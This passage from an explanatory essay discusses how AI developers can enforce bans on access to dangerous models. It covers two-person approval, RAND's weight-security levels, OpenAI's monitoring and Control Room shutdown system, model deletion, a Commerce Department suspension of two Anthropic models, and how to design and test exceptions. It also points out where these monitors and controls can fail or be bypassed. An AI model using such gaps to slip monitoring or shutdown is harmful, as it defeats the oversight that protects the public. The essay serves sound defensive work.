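This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or pressure defeats several safeguards at once. Almost all of the 14% comes from the shared pressure, so adding a third person who feels the same pressure would make hardly any difference. The company would gain much more by finding a second person who is less exposed to that pressure.

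The one-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the actual figure for AI staff. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons failed at Minot because everyone shared a mistaken belief about the missiles. In a laboratory, the shared cause of failure is more likely to be a deadline or a manager both people want to please.

The calculation also assumes that the first person cannot choose the second. In a company of 500, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the other 499 would agree. Asking around is risky, since a colleague might report the request, but close friends may already know each other's views. Assigning the approver by rota would remove that choice. The approver should also work in a team that gains nothing from the deadline and answer to a different manager.

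Different kinds of safeguard can fail together from the same cause. If one executive controls the access list, the log reviewers and the approvers, a single decision can weaken all three. The chief executive has this control at most companies, which is a strong reason to involve somebody from outside.

### Keeping the weights on isolated machines

Much of the current thinking about protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), which had recommended a two-person rule for nuclear weapons in a 1958 study. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. They listed ways to steal a model's weights and, with the experts' help, estimated how feasible each would be for attackers of different strengths. The report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop at each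 level.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable state agencies in their ordinary operations |
| 5 | The same agencies when the theft is a top priority |

Level 3 matters most for a ban on staff access because it is the first level that covers insiders. RAND's measures at this level include an interface that lets people use a model without copying it, since most work with a model does not require free access to its weights. RAND also expects large models to be easier to protect, because trying to copy terabytes of data is more likely to attract attention.

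A banned model should be easier to isolate than a commercial one, which has to stay online to serve customers. Because a banned model has no customers, its developer can disconnect it completely and lose only whatever research the developer still wants to do.

The RAND report covers theft, copying and imitation of the weights but leaves out misuse of approved access, so its levels do not measure whether a ban will hold. A developer could reach level 5 and still have engineers who defy orders by using their approved access to question a forbidden model.

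It is hard to tell which level the leading developers have reached. According to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, this information is not public, and weights are sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security, but it is the company's own account. The main developers do not seem to have reached level 5 yet, since *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offered a first set of requirements for it in 2026 and the think tank IFP has proposed a national effort to get there.

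### OpenAI's safeguards in November 2026

OpenAI described its safeguards in a document on 18 November, four months after the Hugging Face incident. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the document, which sets out three stages for a model: research, use by employees and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Before employees outside research can use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

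This is in effect a temporary ban on access for most of the staff. The rule is clear and they can foresee how the ban will end, so they have less reason to get around it. The weak point is the review, which OpenAI conducts itself while its staff are waiting for the model.

*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI now trains its research models without live internet access. A system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. Output also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable, which is a sensible response to the failure of the automatic shutdown in September.

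These controls mostly monitor models and may miss some of what people do. OpenAI monitors everything its frontier research models do and every internal use of a model that involves tools, but only "most" uses overall. Once a model is in general use by employees, a quick question asked out of curiosity might go unmonitored. OpenAI also concluded from the July incident that isolated machines alone could not contain its most capable models, so it is relying on several safeguards together. Those safeguards would all fail if the people running them were all under the same pressure.

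### Deleting the model

Deletion protects against both curiosity and deadlines because it leaves no model to access. It is also the most expensive safeguard, since the money spent on training is lost. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Deleting a model also ends any research into what made it dangerous.

The developer has to find every copy first. OpenAI's July lockdown missed one saved version for six days, and a copy that survives deletion may stay hidden for much longer.

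A company can reverse even a complete deletion if it still has the data, computers and know-how to retrain the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that one person can pass some of this know-how to another in a brief conversation. Engineers also remember it after the model is deleted, and they may later work for a competitor. Deletion therefore protects well against an employee's impulse but only to a limited extent against a board that changes its mind.

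### Stopping a model at the supplier

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by giving an order to Anthropic, the company that ran them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic had to obtain a licence before it let any foreign person use either model, anywhere in the world. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

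Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for all its customers. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown by 12:25 the next morning, so the shutdown took at most about seven hours.

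A second letter on 26 June allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again, but it made no exception for Fable 5. The restrictions lasted 18 days. The department ended them for both models on 30 June, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) records.

The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Claude, while Anthropic cut off its customers in one evening, mainly because the supplier controls the machines. Users could not quietly continue, whatever their deadlines, and the government needed only one company to comply, which faced legal penalties. A supplier ban works this well only while the supplier holds the only copies. RAND notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding particular copies is pointless.

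The resulting ban was much wider than the government had ordered. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so Americans lost access too. A company that expects such orders could prepare better access lists.

Anthropic's foreign employees were prohibited from accessing their own company's best models, for two weeks in the case of Mythos 5 and 18 days in the case of Fable 5. There does not seem to be a public account of how Anthropic enforced the ban or whether everyone obeyed it.

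The order was also poorly explained. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem minor and the order a misunderstanding, but complied. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) criticises private, one-off directives for leaving industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Another developer whose model had a similar weakness could not have learned from the order what to fix.

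The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and one of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order before the end of the month, so the episode shows how fast a supplier can carry out a ban but not whether this one would have survived a long court challenge.

### Bans with an end date

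Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research is much milder than a permanent ban. Staff know when the wait will end and can use the previous model in the meantime, so a manager who would fight a permanent ban might accept it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He calculates that even if six more generations of Claude appear before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its models, the waits would add only 84 days. Lifland also wants a longer wait but values the practice. He estimates that keeping to 14 days throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, while a 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by three and a half to five months.

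Those estimates assume that people obey the pledge, but its wording leaves room for them not to. It applies to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which models do. The clock starts after training, but developers often keep adjusting a model after its main training run, so someone has to decide when training has finished. A company in a hurry could interpret both terms generously without any employee breaking the rule.

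The pledge also bans using the model for a particular purpose but doesn't ban access to it. Staff can open the model on the first day to test its safety, and an access log would record that they used it but not necessarily why. The company could make violations easier to spot by giving accounts only to its safety and security teams for the first 14 days.

Another weakness of a fixed end date is that the ban expires whether or not the company has solved the problem. OpenAI's September pause instead ended once the company had investigated and addressed the security gap, on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. But a pause with no fixed end date can drag on, and the pressure to declare the problem solved grows every week. It would be safer to require both a minimum wait and a review, so that the ban cannot end early after a quick review or expire without one.

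### Designing exceptions

A ban on a useful model will need exceptions, and whoever grants them should not benefit from them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

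If exceptions to a ban followed the 2025 arrangement, the executives responsible for beating competitors could overrule the safety group. A better rule would extend two-person approval to the top of the company by requiring both the executives and the safety group to agree to an exception. The executives could still refuse one on their own, because a refusal puts nobody in contact with the model.

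Each exception should expire automatically. If a laboratory grants four exceptions a month and none expires, 48 are in force after a year. If each lasts 30 days, only about four are in force at any time. People will ask to renew many of them, so reviewers need to compare each request with the original reason for the ban, not with the last exception. NASA came to accept more and more damage to the space shuttle's O-rings because it compared new damage with what it had already accepted.

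The exemption in the Commerce Department's letter of 26 June was suitably narrow. It applied to particular groups and only one of the two models, and left the rest of the ban in place. It was less transparent, since Anthropic described the organisations that regained access only as US ones that "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

A company could publish the number of exceptions to its ban, their purposes and how long they last. It probably should not publish the names of the staff involved, because that would tell spies whom to approach, but it could give the names to an outside auditor. If the published number rises from 5 to 50 in a year, readers will know that the ban is weakening even if nobody has broken it.

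Emergencies need their own procedure. Hospitals often let a doctor open a blocked patient record in an emergency if the doctor gives a reason, and somebody checks the case later. A laboratory could use the same procedure for an engineer who needs a banned system to repair a public model at night. The access controls would alert the security team at once and end the access after an hour. Without this procedure, the engineer may have to choose between breaking the ban and leaving the fault until morning.

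### The cost to safety research

Strict security can slow down people trying to make a model safe. Researchers who study how a model works internally need to read its weights, so an interface that only answers questions is not enough. If every session needs a second person's approval, they may run fewer experiments. The Commerce order also kept Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom presumably worked on safety, away from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for slightly longer. If competitors keep making models more capable in the meantime, safety research could fall further behind.

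This objection is serious against a total ban but weaker against one that starts with capabilities research, as Anthropic's waiting period does, because safety researchers keep their access and get two weeks' head start. Most other safety work can be done through the kind of copy-resistant interface RAND recommends, and a small team with an exception can do the rest on isolated machines.

A company can also speed up approvals without making them useless. If a researcher opens a model 20 times a day and each approval takes ten minutes, the approver spends more than three hours a day on one colleague. A single approval for a week's work on a stated experiment would take ten minutes. The researcher could then use the model for something else, but the company could check for this by comparing the logs with the stated experiment at the end of the week.

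Safeguards will still delay some experiments by days, but that may be worth accepting because the theft of a dangerous model's weights may be permanent. This argument is much weaker for a model whose main danger is embarrassing its owner, so the strictest rules should apply only to models that could do lasting harm.

### Testing a ban

A company could test most of these safeguards without letting anybody misuse a model. To test the logs, an authorised tester could open the model without warning the people who monitor them, and the company could measure how long they take to respond. If they catch 95 of 100 such tests within an hour, a real violator would have good reason to expect to be caught. An outside group should run some of the tests, since employees may know when a drill is coming.

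Testers could check two-person approval by making requests that the rules say approvers must refuse, some in quiet weeks and some just before a major deadline. If approvers wrongly accept one request in ten under deadline pressure, 30 requests made under that pressure have a 96% chance of exposing at least one mistake. A large difference in error rates between quiet and busy weeks would be evidence that both approvers' mistakes have a common cause, and the company could then move approvers away from the teams with the deadlines.

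Testers could also hide a harmless dummy file labelled as a copy of the weights and see whether the next inventory finds it. They could check whether people with expired exceptions can still open the model, a simple test that a company could run every night.

The company should decide in advance what would count as a failure. If it sets the standard after seeing the results, it may explain away bad ones, as NASA did when its limit for O-ring erosion turned out to be wrong. An independent evaluator could keep a copy of the standard.

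It is much harder to test whether the company's leaders will keep the ban when it hurts the business. A drill cannot reproduce the pressure they face when a competitor releases a stronger model. Evaluators could instead compare the months before and after such a release, looking at the number of exceptions, the time spent on each review and any changes to the ban's wording. If the release doubles the number of exceptions and halves the time spent on each review, the ban is weakening, even if the access logs show no violations.
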